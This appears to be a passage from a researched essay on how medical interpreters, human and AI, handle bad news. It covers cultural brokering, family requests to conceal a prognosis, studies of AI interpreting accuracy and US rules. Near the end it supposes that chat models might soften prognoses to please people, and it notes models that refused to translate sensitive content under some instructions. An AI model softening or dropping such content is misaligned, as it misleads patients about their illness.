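These roles can be hard to keep separate in practice. One mediator whom Luetke Lanfer and colleagues interviewed had a medical background. When a paediatrician could not read a Syrian child's vaccination card and proposed repeating all the vaccinations, the mediator told the mother this was wrong, interpreted the mother's question, and then asked the doctor about testing the child's antibodies instead. She may well have been right, but NCIHC asks interpreters not to give medical advice even when they have the knowledge to do so. The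 card was in Arabic, so she could also have offered to read it out. That would have given the doctor the missing information without anyone having to rely on her medical opinion.

### What an interpreter can say, and when

Most open interventions are short. The table shows how an interpreter might have used them in the kidney case, with invented wording.

| Moment | What the interpreter might say |
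|---|---|
| Before the consultation | "What does the patient know already, and what will you be telling them?" |
| The meaning is unclear | "Do you mean that surgery is impossible, or that no treatment would help?" |
| A cultural difference may matter | "Some patients from this background expect a doctor to ask first how much they want to know. Would you like to ask?" |
| The wording is brutal | "I will interpret that as you said it. Would you like to put it another way first?" |
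| Afterwards | "The patient asked me twice about an operation. I don't think the news got through." |

Meeting beforehand probably helps most with interpreters who can't bear to say something. *Inuit interpreters engaged in end-of-life care in Nunavik, Northern Quebec* advises doctors and nurses to explain difficult news to the interpreter in advance, which gives the interpreter time to ask questions and deal with their own emotions. The doctor should also explain the reasons for a painful message, so the interpreter can convey its spirit and handle the patient's reaction. An interpreter who first hears "nothing I can do" in a corridor, before seeing the patient, can be upset there and ask what "nothing" covers.

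Asking a question is usually the easiest way for an interpreter to intervene during the consultation. Wu and Rawal (2017), in *It's the difference between life and death*, interviewed 15 professional interpreters in Toronto about patient safety. When a dose sounded wrong, one of them would pretend to have misunderstood and ask the doctor to confirm it. This is slightly dishonest towards the doctor, who may never learn that the interpreter had spotted a mistake. Interpreters have less need to pretend with bad news, because phrases such as "nothing I can do" are often unclear and the interpreter really doesn't know what the doctor means.

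Under standard 2.3, NCIHC asks interpreters to create "conversational space", in which the doctor and patient work through a misunderstanding themselves. Suppose the kidney patient replies, "So when is the operation?" The interpreter could explain, probably correctly, that there won't be one, but passing on the question lets the doctor see that the patient hasn't understood and leaves the doctor to answer it. If the misunderstanding persists, the interpreter can say that the two seem to be talking about different things.

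Telling both sides about an intervention can be awkward when the news is bad. If the interpreter asks the doctor to be gentler and reports the request word for word, the patient learns that something terrible is coming before anyone has said what it is. If the interpreter asked for an explanation, "I asked the doctor to explain what he meant" is true and tells the patient enough. If the interpreter asked only for gentler words, "I asked the doctor whether he wanted to say it differently" is more honest. A patient who wants to know more can then ask.

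A debrief comes too late to change what the patient heard that day, unless the doctor goes back to the patient. It can still help the next patient, since the doctor may not know how a sentence sounded. Under standard 9.2, interpreters can also report a pattern of disrespect to a supervisor. If a doctor tells patient after patient "There's nothing I can do," an interpreter can help more by reporting the pattern than by softening the sentence each time.

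### Did the resident deceive his patient?

Letting a clinician rephrase is the most attractive of these steps, because it spares the patient and the clinician knows what the patient has heard. Its drawback is that the patient can miss what the clinician first said. The resident who called a man's scoliosis "the worst case I have ever seen", for example, changed this to say he was very happy to meet the man when the interpreter asked about it.

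In the account that Bhalla and colleagues quote, the resident jumped up and exclaimed "with a great smile on his face". The interpreter could see that the patient was unsure what to make of this. The next sentence the patient heard sounded like a translation of the exclamation, so he presumably believed that the doctor had jumped up because he was pleased to meet him. That belief was false, or at least very incomplete. The patient also didn't know that the interpreter and the resident had discussed what to tell him.

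On the other hand, people have some right to withdraw what they have blurted out. The resident wasn't speaking to the patient, and once he had thought about it, he didn't want to say it to the patient. The interpreter then accurately conveyed the only message the resident chose to send. If the resident misled the patient, he did so himself, as a doctor who speaks the patient's language could.

Both arguments have force, but on balance this was a mild deception, and the resident was mostly responsible. The interpreter asked a good question, but she contributed to the deception by letting his new sentence pass for a translation of the old one. She could have said, "The doctor made a remark, and I asked him what he would like me to tell you. He says he is very happy to meet you." This would have slightly embarrassed the resident, but the patient could have asked about the remark. NCIHC's draft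 supports this approach, since under it interpreters convey side comments and report side conversations.

The stakes would be higher with the kidney tumor. If the interpreter asked the doctor to rephrase "There's nothing I can do about it", the doctor might say, "Tell him we'll see him again in a month." The interpreter would then faithfully pass on an evasion that their own question had prompted. This is still better than an evasion the interpreter made up, because the doctor knows that the patient hasn't heard the news and is responsible for that. But the interpreter shouldn't stop there. They could ask the doctor, "Would you like him to know that you can't operate?"

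### When the family asks for silence

Cultures differ on who should hear the news. Wiking, Sundquist and Saleh-Stattin (2013), in *Consultations between Immigrant Patients, Their Interpreters, and Their General Practitioners*, interviewed ten patients, nine interpreters and ten doctors at health centres in Stockholm. One interpreter said that Swedish doctors tell patients directly that they have cancer, but "we do not do that in our countries". Instead, they said, the family hears first and explains it to the patient gradually, because an elderly patient might lose the will to live. A Syrian mediator in the German study said that doctors in Syria might tell the relatives the truth but tell the patient that the illness is manageable.

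A broker could accurately report this custom to an oncologist, but the custom doesn't show what a particular patient wants. *Prognostic communication preferences of migrant patients and their relatives* (2012) is an interview study with 73 patients, including 42 Chinese, Arabic and Greek migrants, and 65 relatives from nine cancer clinics in Sydney. The researchers interviewed people in their preferred language after a consultation about prognosis.

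Contrary to earlier research, the migrant patients often wanted to know their prognosis, but their families preferred that the doctor not disclose it. They wanted to meet the oncologist first, without the patient, and direct what the patient heard and how. Nearly all the patients, whatever their background, wanted an authoritative oncologist to give them the information in a caring and personal way.

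The researchers looked for themes in interviews, so "often" can't be turned into a percentage. The sample may also be skewed towards openness, since a family that wanted to hide a prognosis from a patient would be unlikely to encourage them to join a study of prognosis. Still, a few dozen interviews are enough to show that relatives can't be relied on to speak for the patient.

JONS's *Lost in Translation?* (2017), a report in an American cancer-care journal, describes a talk by Phyllis Butow, who led the Australian recordings of cancer consultations. She said that some relatives had directly asked the interpreter not to give patients the accurate prognosis, because it would only scare them. Patients often noticed that someone was withholding information and said they wanted the truth. Butow's work was also in Sydney, so her account may not be independent of the interview study, but it adds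 that concealment often fails. A patient who notices knows that the news is bad but has nobody to discuss it with.

Suppose a daughter stops the interpreter outside the consulting room and says, "Please don't tell my father it's cancer." The interpreter could explain that they have to interpret whatever the doctor says, and that they will tell the doctor what she has asked. An interpreter who quietly agrees will soften the news for her, while one who only quotes the code may lose her trust without helping her father.

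The doctor can then ask the father how much he wants to know, and whether he would rather the doctor spoke to his daughter. If he says, "Tell my daughter," the doctor can do so, as she wanted, and the interpreter has nothing to hide. NCIHC advises interpreters that relying on relatives for decisions can be a cultural value and doesn't necessarily mean that a patient lacks autonomy.

A patient whose doctor asks this with a scan in hand will guess the result, so the question works better at the first appointment, before anyone has bad news. The interpreter can't arrange that, but can suggest it in a briefing.

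### When custom gives the news to elders

Brokering is harder when the interpreter is the wrong person to speak. In Nunavik, health teams expected Inuit interpreters to break news that custom leaves to elders. *Inuit interpreters engaged in end-of-life care in Nunavik, Northern Quebec* is based on conversations with 24 current and former interpreters, many with no formal training. The hospitals and health centres employed the interpreters as attendants, who also cleaned, fed patients and sterilised equipment.

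Some of these interpreters relayed the doctor's prognosis exactly, while others told patients that only God knew when someone would die. One interpreter, whose patient was also her friend, conveyed how serious the cancer was through gestures and vague statements. Another said that many people had come back to thank her for not saying that they had cancer. She said they had a rough idea and that she had given them hope.

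These accounts support indirectness better than anything in the kidney case does. The interpreters knew their patients well and had reason to think that a hint would be enough. They also had to face the consequences of what they said. After one told a sick man, "You might die soon," as the doctor wanted, people in the community demanded to know why. Hospital interpreters, who had fewer personal ties to patients, were more inclined to be direct.

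However, the gratitude is weaker evidence than it looks, because interpreters hear from patients who understood the hint and liked it. Patients who missed it and died unprepared can't complain, and their relatives may never learn what the doctor said. "They had a rough idea" is also the interpreter's own judgement.

Some of what these interpreters did secretly could be done openly. "Only God knows" is partly a fair correction to a doctor who has been too definite about how long someone has to live. The study's guidance for doctors includes telling patients that even doctors cannot know the time of death. If the interpreter explains beforehand the belief that only God knows this, the doctor can say, "I can't know the day, but I think it will be months and not years." The patient then gets the estimate in a form compatible with their faith.

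Explaining the elders' role to the doctor isn't enough, because the doctor may fully accept it and still have no elder in the room. Someone has to ask the patient whether they want an elder there, find a suitable person, and delay the conversation until that person arrives. The interpreter can't simply fetch an elder, because of patient confidentiality. If a hospital relies on interpreters to deliver the news because nobody has made these arrangements, it is asking them to break a custom, and a briefing only warns them of this.

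### When a broker is wrong

Clinicians and patients usually can't check what an interpreter tells them about a culture, just as they usually can't check the translation. In one case that Bhalla and colleagues report, an interpreter twice told a patient's wife to listen to her husband, because "a good Hispanic, Christian woman obeys her husband". This was the interpreter's own view of how a woman should behave. If the interpreter had told the doctor that Hispanic wives defer to their husbands, it would have sounded like cultural brokering, and the doctor might have stopped asking the wife what she thought.

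Interpreters may not notice that they are doing this. One author quoted by Bhalla and colleagues found it difficult to always tell "what is culture-specific and what is personal opinion". Someone who grew up in a community has opinions shaped by it, and may have left it 20 years ago. Luetke Lanfer and colleagues warn that mediators can become gatekeepers of cultural knowledge, and that their discretion may undermine the patient's or doctor's autonomy.

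NCIHC's safeguards are in standards 6.1 to 6.4. Under 6.1, interpreters treat what they know about a culture as only a hypothesis about how any one person lives it, and confirm it with that person before acting on it. Under 6.2, they examine their own assumptions and choose words that don't stereotype, such as saying that many speakers of a language "have probably heard of" a belief. Under 6.3 and 6.4, they tell all parties about a difference that seems to be affecting understanding, invite people to explain their own ideas, and help them negotiate.

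If the interpreter follows these standards, the patient can correct the interpreter's assumptions about their culture. For example, the interpreter might say, "Some people from your country prefer the doctor to speak to the family first, and I have mentioned this to the doctor. Is that true for you?" The patient can then say no, which they couldn't do if the interpreter had only made the remark to the doctor in English before the patient arrived.

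Nearly everyone recommends that doctor and interpreter talk privately before bad news is delivered. This helps them prepare, but without the patient there, a stereotype can go unchallenged. An interpreter who told a Sydney oncologist beforehand that Chinese patients would rather not know their prognosis would have misdescribed some of the patients in the interview study. The interpreter should therefore suggest questions for the doctor to ask the patient, rather than tell the doctor what the patient wants.

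### Time, authority and the evidence for preparation

One objection to a larger role for interpreters is the lack of time. One of the Stockholm doctors told Wiking and colleagues that consultations lasted no longer with an interpreter than without one. Interpreting already takes up much of that time, and every explanation takes more. Mediators in Germany coped by leaving out what they judged irrelevant, so an interpreter who stops to explain a custom may have to summarise something else. Interpreters should save interruptions for misunderstandings that would change what the patient decides, such as one about whether the kidney patient will have an operation.

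Another obstacle is that some clinicians take an intervention as a challenge to their authority. Bhalla and colleagues found that interpreters could lose their jobs for stepping outside the conduit role. An interpreter in Toronto told Wu and Rawal that someone who raised a safety problem might not be welcome at that clinic next time. Softening carries no such risk because nobody notices it. Clinicians who resent interruptions therefore make silent changes more likely, even though most would probably be more upset by a changed prognosis than by a question.

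Clinicians' concerns here are about responsibility as well as status. In *Communication Skills of Medical Interpreters*, an interview study of healthcare professionals and interpreters, one respondent argued that interpreters should never answer for a doctor or a patient, because medical professionals could not then be held responsible for the information they provide. This is a good objection to softening and to interpreters who answer patients' questions themselves. It is much weaker against an interpreter who says, "The interpreter thinks the patient may have misunderstood," since the doctor hears the remark and decides how to respond.

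Agreeing on roles beforehand would remove some of the friction, because an interpreter who has been invited to act as a cultural broker is less likely to seem insubordinate when they do. Norris and colleagues interviewed professional interpreters about end-of-life discussions for a 2005 paper in the *Journal of Palliative Medicine*. According to a summary on EthnoMed (2006), a website about culture and health care, they recommended, like Pham's team, that doctors and interpreters first settle whether the doctor expects strict interpreting or cultural brokering. They also suggested a short meeting afterwards.

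The evidence that this improves conversations is thin. Norris's team collected opinions about what would help from interpreters, who have an interest in being better informed and more respected. Bhalla and colleagues cite an author who saw positive changes after a single team introduced a "pre-huddle", in which clinicians briefed the interpreter on the patient's condition and the goal of treatment and asked about likely language and cultural problems. *Inuit interpreters engaged in end-of-life care in Nunavik, Northern Quebec* cites Schenker and colleagues' 2012 national survey of interpreters for the finding that they often lack training in how to deliver bad news or tell families about a death. A survey can't show that training or briefing interpreters changes what patients hear.

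An example from Butow's talk suggests that briefing the interpreter may not be enough. According to JONS, an oncologist told the interpreter that he wanted the patient to know her diagnosis so that she could trust him. He then said that she had stage IIIA lung cancer, which is fairly advanced, and the interpreter told her that it was at an "initial stage". The interpreter may have been a relative, since Butow's examples included relatives as well as professionals, and the mistranslation may have been accidental. But the doctor had briefed the interpreter, as the advice recommends, and the patient was still misinformed about her illness. To find out how often briefing works, researchers would have to record consultations with and without it and compare how much of the bad news got through.

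## AI systems that interpret between clinicians and patients

The interpreter in the kidney case could not bring themselves to repeat the doctor's words. Most of the motives interpreters give for softening bad news, such as their own distress or a private request from a worried relative, don't apply to software, but software can still lose or change parts of a message.

Hospitals and clinics have begun to buy AI interpreting systems. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026), a report for the California Health Care Foundation, lists established interpreting companies that have added automated interpreters and start-ups that mainly sell them. One start-up, No Barrier, claims to serve more than 150 sites in 12 American states.

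### From the doctor's voice to a synthetic one

Most systems are a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser turns what the doctor says into text, a translation program or a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) puts the text into the other language, and a speech synthesiser reads the result aloud. LingualAI, an app from the medical university UTHealth Houston, adds a stage after recognition that refines the transcript using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary.

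Suppose a doctor says, "I'm afraid we can't operate, and more treatment probably won't help." The table gives invented examples of what could go wrong at each stage.

| Stage | What goes wrong | What the patient hears |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | "Can't" becomes "can" | The doctor can operate |
| Refinement | "I'm afraid" disappears as filler | The same news, more coldly |
| Translation | "Probably won't" becomes "won't" or "might not" | More or less certainty than the doctor had |
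| Speech synthesis | The voice is flat, or pauses in the wrong place | The right words, without the doctor's regret |

Each program works from whatever the one before it produced. If the speech recogniser turns "can't" into "can", the translation program will produce a fluent promise of surgery, and nothing about it will sound wrong. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, looked for words that a language model dropped, replaced or added, and for lines it assigned to the wrong speaker. Assigning a line to the wrong speaker could turn a relative's "he doesn't need to know" into the doctor's opinion.

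An AI interpreter that works from an ordinary transcript is more likely to lose tone than facts, because the transcript leaves out the speaker's voice. A doctor who says "There's nothing I can do" gently and one who says it irritably produce the same text, and the speech synthesiser has to set its tone from the words alone. NCIHC's codes treat tone as part of the message, so the system fails part of the duty of accuracy even when every word is right.

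A single speech model avoids the problem in principle. It translates speech directly into speech, without a written transcript in between, so it could carry over a hesitation or a lowered voice. It also gives the doctor less to check, unless it produces a transcript as well. None of the comparisons described below reports a test of such a model, so its advantage for bad news is only a possibility.

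The degree of certainty a clinician expresses is mostly at risk in translation. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, report that machine translation, unlike human translation, narrows a text's range of meaning, particularly in words that express how sure a speaker is. A patient might then hear the same word for a doctor's "probably", "I suspect" and "it's possible". Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, argues that machines can make cautious advice sound definite or urgent advice sound optional. Her article is opinion and presents no data, but either change would matter in a prognosis.

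### Google Translate against trained interpreters

The most direct comparison with human interpreters is *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026), which tested a free phone app on 14 excerpts of doctors' speech from recordings of outpatient visits. The excerpts averaged 78.5 words and kept the doctors' "ahs" and "ums". In early 2026, a researcher read each excerpt aloud into Google Translate on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Interpreters heard the original recordings and interpreted the same excerpts, so each method produced 84 renderings.

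Professional translators who had not seen the originals translated the renderings back into English. Two researchers marked differences from the originals, and a clinician with 25 years' experience judged which differences were clinically significant, without knowing the language of the rendering or whether a person or the app had produced it.

| Language | App: clinically wrong, out of 14 | Interpreter: clinically wrong, out of 14 |
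|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

The Amharic interpreter made three of the four human errors and did only slightly better than the app. In the other languages, the interpreters made one clinically significant error in 70 renderings and the app made 24. The app's renderings were clinically wrong 14.3% of the time in Spanish and Vietnamese and 42.9% of the time in the four languages less common in the United States.

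One translation turned "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" into "If you don't have a headache every morning." The clinician counted this as a serious error because it could confuse a patient about when to take medicine. Dropping "even" from a prognosis could be just as harmful. "It will come back even if we treat it" would become "It will come back if we treat it", and the patient might refuse treatment.

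A third of the app's renderings were clinically wrong, but one serious mistake anywhere in a stretch of nearly 80 words was enough to count, so the share of sentences with such mistakes may have been smaller. Doctors using an app would probably also say less at a time. On the other hand, a researcher read aloud to the app, while the interpreters worked from recordings of real visits. In a real visit, background noise and people talking over each other might have made the app's results worse.

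The interpreters had completed a four-week course, and none held national board certification, although a March preprint of the study, *There's not an APP for That* (2026), called them certified. The published paper's abstract repeats the preprint's test statistics, which don't match those in the paper's results section, but the difference in clinical errors is highly significant by either set.

None of the excerpts that Feinberg and colleagues reproduce is close to the kidney case. They concern a physical examination, a possible cyst, blood pressure, low blood sugar and a kidney test. The study shows that the app was unreliable with ordinary medical talk, but it gives no direct evidence about how the app interprets a terminal diagnosis.

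Clinicians may not notice such errors. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live voice translation in which health professionals reported achieving their goals in more than 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%.

### Purpose-built apps and large language models

LingualAI came much closer to human interpreters. In *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026), actors performed three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations in English and Spanish. The app and two certified interpreters each interpreted all 33 lines, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings from 1 to 5 without being told which were the app's. The researchers decided beforehand to count the app as no worse than the interpreters on a given quality if it scored less than 0.3 points below them, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

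The app passed the tests for meaning (4.70, against 4.82 for the interpreters), terminology (4.75 against 4.81) and completeness. It failed on clarity, cultural appropriateness and every measure of voice. For prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, it scored 4.30 against 4.89. Singh and colleagues noticed that the app used a rigid, mechanical rhythm to deliver a doctor's reassurance that swelling should go down.

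These results support using the app for routine Spanish conversations more than for bad news. The study came from the university that built the app, the scripts covered one specialty, and the raters agreed only modestly with each other. A high average can also hide a rare but serious error. An app that interpreted 32 of the 33 lines perfectly and reversed the meaning of the last would still average about 4.9. The app also took an average of 9.7 seconds per message, so a patient could see a doctor's grave expression for many seconds before learning the reason for it.

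Large language models translate well when they start from a good transcript. Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, recorded 20 heart and lung consultations at a hospital in Taiwan. Between April and September 2025, they translated the conversations with GPT-4o (the model then behind ChatGPT), Google Translate, and UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app that relies mainly on Google's translation technology. Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 exchanges from 0 to 5. The median score was 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for each of the other two.

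The researchers helped GPT-4o by giving it typed transcripts, so it never had to recognise speech, and by telling it who was speaking and what kind of clinic the conversation came from. They also left out exchanges that all three systems translated identically, which probably removed many easy ones. The study had no human interpreter for comparison. The columns in the paper's table of patient-style satisfaction ratings appear to be swapped, since UD Talk has the top score in the table but ChatGPT has it in the text.

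The evidence on written translation is stronger. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Ray and colleagues found GPT-4o comparable to professional translators at translating individual instructions for children's care into Spanish. Martos and colleagues, also in 2025, tested AI translations of discharge instructions in Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. They found the AI no worse than professionals only in Spanish, and only on adequacy and error severity. Briva-Iglesias calls the research on direct speech translation in healthcare thinner and harder to interpret.

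Some companies claim better results. Opalite Health, a start-up founded by researchers, cites a peer-reviewed study with Johns Hopkins Medicine in which its translations were better than those of certified interpreters. Haynes took this claim from interviews and company materials, and it needs independent confirmation. Still, a free app or a 2025 model is a poor basis for judging every current system.

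### Which of an interpreter's duties the systems perform

In July 2024 NCIHC's board approved a list of questions for hospitals to ask before buying an automated interpreter. In *Guidance For Healthcare Organizations Evaluating the Potential Use of AI-generated Interpreting*, Roat (2024) asks how a machine would perform each duty in the interpreters' code.

LingualAI nearly matched certified interpreters in Spanish, and GPT-4o scored well when working from transcripts. The Google app left things out and sometimes reversed the meaning. Human interpreters tend to omit things when speeches are long. Software should have an advantage here because a recogniser can store a long speech, but the Google app's omissions show that storage doesn't ensure a complete rendering.

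None of the three studies reported a system asking a speaker what they meant. Chao and colleagues ruled this out by telling GPT-4o to produce only the translation. Singh and colleagues designed LingualAI to call in a human interpreter when confidence is low, but their comparison didn't test this. It might not help in the kidney case, because "There's nothing I can do about it" is easy to recognise and translate. A program could score its own output as reliable even though it is unclear whether the doctor meant surgery or all treatment.

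No researcher reported a system announcing and correcting a mistake. LingualAI does display its transcript and translation on a screen, so an English-speaking doctor can see that it has written "can" for "can't" and repeat the sentence. This is an advantage over a human interpreter, because the doctor can't see what an interpreter has understood. But a doctor who can't read Spanish can catch only speech recognition errors this way, not translation errors.

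Interpreters watch a listener's face and posture for signs of confusion, as well as listening to the answer. The systems in these studies received only speech or text. An accurate app would translate a question that revealed a misunderstanding, but it would have nothing to translate if a confused patient only nodded.

Clinicians rated the cultural appropriateness of LingualAI's phrasing. The studies did not examine whether a system could mediate between cultures, for example by telling a doctor that a patient might want relatives present, or whether it could warn of a danger to the patient.

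The researchers gave the systems isolated stretches of speech or finished transcripts, so the systems had little chance to perform the last four duties. More recent language models could probably ask a question or point out a custom if developers set them up to. But a system allowed to add to the doctor's words could also rephrase them, and developers would have to test whether it told both doctor and patient when it did.

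### What the rules allow

American rules treat machine translation of documents differently from live interpreting. The current regulations under Section 1557, which the US health department published in the Federal Register (2024), require a qualified person to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
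- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A letter telling a patient that cancer has spread would need a human reviewer on at least two of these grounds. But Haynes points out that the regulations define machine translation as the automated translation of *text*. In a spoken conversation, no one has time to review each sentence before the patient hears it.

Live interpreting is still regulated. Patients are entitled to a qualified interpreter, and Haynes concludes that neither federal nor Californian rules recognise AI as a stand-alone substitute for one. She reports that the health department has said AI may support translation but cannot replace a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related contexts. There is more room for AI in administrative conversations, such as booking an appointment. Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer whom Haynes interviewed,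 said the rules don't clearly define a "critical" conversation, though any reasonable definition would probably include a terminal prognosis.

These requirements are still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity, and the department confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) on June 2 that the other provisions remain. Enforcement is less certain. A lawyer at the National Health Law Program told Haynes that sharp swings in federal policy had made consistent enforcement difficult, and the present administration's AI plan sets no standards for automated interpreting.

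Professional bodies have focused on when to use AI. Roat asks whether patients and clinicians can refuse it each time and have a qualified person instead, how staff would switch to a human mid-conversation, and who is liable for errors. NCIHC had "significant concerns" about services with no human involved but did not call for a ban.

People from the interpreting industry founded the SAFE AI Task Force in 2023. Its slides from October 2024, *Interpreting with Integrity*, set out a procedure for choosing between a human interpreter and AI. The organisation first decides whether a conversation is low risk. If it isn't, the organisation uses a human interpreter. If it is, the organisation goes on to consider how simple the content is and how capable the AI is. A conversation that delivers bad news is not low risk, so under this procedure it requires a human interpreter.

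The SAFE AI Task Force published the first part of a toolkit for buyers of AI interpreting on August 27, 2025, according to Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*. MultiLingual's *SAFE AI Task Force and CoSET Release “AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit – Part A”* describes its contents, which include a way to score the risk of each use and decide when to hand over to a person, and contract terms that require a pilot and human backup.

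In California, Haynes found that health organisations were mostly trying AI on low-risk work, such as reminders and drafts that a translator then corrects. Opalite's customers already use its system in clinical discussions. The company says the system automatically flags complex or sensitive conversations for human review and lets staff correct translations as they happen. A correction a few seconds late can still fix a wrong dose, but it is less useful when a patient has already been wrongly told that the doctor can operate.

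### When nobody can interpret

Contra Costa Health, a public health system near San Francisco, has 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities. Staff told Haynes that patients had arrived at the emergency room or in labor speaking languages that neither the staff interpreters nor an outside telephone service covered. County policy requires a human to check AI output in all direct communication with patients, but clinicians have some discretion in emergencies, for example to share test results when there is no interpreter.

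The case for AI in such a place is that it has to be better than gestures or a frightened ten-year-old interpreting. It also costs less than an interpreter. Singh and colleagues estimate that running LingualAI for a ten-minute conversation costs three or four cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by telephone or video. Some patients' families want it too. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, parents and other caregivers imagined using AI in the evenings, at weekends, or for a quick question to a nurse when getting an interpreter seemed too much trouble.

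The realistic alternative to an app may be a relative, and relatives often make errors and sometimes hide a prognosis. An app might do better on both counts, but none of the comparisons above had an app and relatives interpret the same speech.

Only 8% of the 2,543 respondents to the SAFE AI Task Force's survey agreed that a machine interpreter is better than none. This is weak evidence of what patients want, because many respondents provided or arranged interpreting for a living, and the survey began in November 2023, well before researchers ran the tests described above.

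A stronger objection is that AI tends to be worst in the languages with the fewest interpreters. The Google app's rate of clinically significant errors was three times as high in the less common languages as in Spanish and Vietnamese. An app would probably help speakers of Khmu, one of the languages Contra Costa struggles to cover, less than it would help Spanish speakers, who can usually get an interpreter anyway.

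Lopez Vera argues that, whether or not AI is better than nothing, hospitals will come to treat it as an acceptable replacement for human interpreters, which would normalise a lower standard of care for people who don't speak English. This is plausible, since AI costs less. It is a reason for hospitals to record why they used AI each time and how long they tried to find a person, but it doesn't justify leaving a patient unable to communicate when no interpreter can be found.

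Much bad news can also wait for an interpreter. A doctor who finds an inoperable tumor can usually arrange one for the next day, while a surgeon may need consent for an operation at two in the morning. If the patient is dying, or asks directly, a short conversation through an app seems better than saying nothing. The doctor should use plain language with one fact per sentence, ask the patient to repeat the news in their own words, and go over it again with an interpreter as soon as possible.

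### Does AI soften bad news?

No published study appears to examine whether AI systems soften bad news when they interpret or translate it. The nearest research is about emotion in other kinds of text, and it doesn't clearly suggest softening.

*Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) examines translations of fiction by two systems, TowerPlus and NLLB. Both tended to produce more emotion-related words than the original contained. Their results agreed on calm passages and differed most on highly emotional ones. If anything, this suggests that the systems added emotion rather than flattening it, but counting emotion words doesn't show whether a message has become milder, since "don't worry" contains the emotion word "worry".

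In the study *Beyond Semantics* (2026), small language models largely preserved the emotion of short texts translated into another language and back. Telling two of the models to pay attention to emotion made their results worse. In rare cases, a model refused to translate sensitive content under one instruction but translated it under another. Such a refusal during a consultation would be an omission, though an obvious one if the app went silent.

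These findings may not carry over to a doctor's prognosis, which may contain few emotion words. "There's nothing I can do about it" contains none. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI in health interpreting, lists cancer and end-of-life care among the conversations where missing the emotional tone is most worrying, but that is a judgement about how much such errors matter.

Chat models in particular might soften bad news, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer kind answers to harsh ones. A hospital might also instruct a model to be compassionate. But a model told only to translate may do so without softening anything. A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the question.

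Researchers would start with recordings of doctors giving bad news, or of actors performing transcripts of real consultations. They would match each piece of bad news with a routine statement and a piece of good news of similar length. A system that merely makes mistakes should make them in all three kinds of statement, and one that moves everything towards the middle would also make good news sound worse.

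Several professional interpreters and several AI systems would then interpret the same recordings into at least one widely spoken language and one poorly served language. The systems should include a phone app, a single speech model, and a chat model tested with two separate instructions, one to translate exactly and one to be compassionate. Researchers would record each system's version and date and run it several times, because its output can vary.

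Bilingual coders would compare each rendering directly with the original, because back-translation could hide the softening they were looking for. If researchers needed back-translation for a rare language, they could use more than one back-translator, much as *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) checks whether results depend on which model translates back. Coders should read transcripts of the renderings, or hear one actor read them all, since the raters in the LingualAI study may have recognised the synthetic voice. Other coders could rate the original audio of the renderings for tone.

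The coders would use the same ratings as in the study of interpreters proposed earlier, and the main measure would be the balance between milder and harsher renderings. Suppose a system changes 24 of 100 pieces of bad news. If 13 become milder and 11 harsher, the system is making errors in both directions, but if 20 become milder and four harsher, it is softening the news. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would happen about once in 650 tries.

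Researchers could also play each rendering to people who speak the language and ask them whether the doctor can operate and whether more treatment will help. A phrase that coders call milder may leave listeners with the same beliefs as a blunter one, in which case only the wording is gentler.

Interpreters who work from a recording in an office have no patient in front of them, so they may not feel the pity or dread that makes interpreters soften bad news. The comparison could therefore make people look more faithful than they are in a clinic, and the AI systems look worse than they should. At least some of the interpreters should work in a live consultation with an actor as the patient, while the AI systems interpret the same doctor's words.

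## AI systems that summarise or relay difficult messages

An interpreting app's job, like a human interpreter's, is to reproduce what the doctor said. People also use AI to change difficult messages. A patient might paste an oncologist's letter into a chatbot and ask for the main points, or an oncologist might ask for a kinder draft. The duty of accuracy can't apply unchanged to these tasks, because a summary has to leave some things out.

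### Summarising, rewriting and relaying

| Task | Whom the assistant serves | Who can see the original | What the other person may reasonably assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a message for the person who received it | The reader | The reader, if they kept it and can understand it | The sender may assume that the reader has had a fair chance to learn the main facts |
| Rewriting a draft for the sender | The sender | Only the sender | The recipient may assume that the sender has read the final text and means it |
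| Relaying a message as someone's agent | The person or organisation that gave it the errand | Usually only the sender | The recipient may assume that the agent is passing on what the sender wants them to know |

A summary has to leave things out, so a better test than completeness is whether readers who saw the original would find that the summary had misled them about something that affects a decision. They would have a fair complaint if they read "the scan showed changes in your liver" in the summary and later found "the cancer has spread to your liver" in the letter, but not if the summary had only left out the name of the scanner.

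An assistant that rewrites a draft has much more freedom than an interpreter, because the sender hasn't yet said anything to the recipient. A doctor may soften their own letter with an assistant's help, provided they read the result. If the assistant changes "won't help" to "may not help" and the doctor signs the letter without noticing, the patient receives a more hopeful prognosis than the doctor intended.

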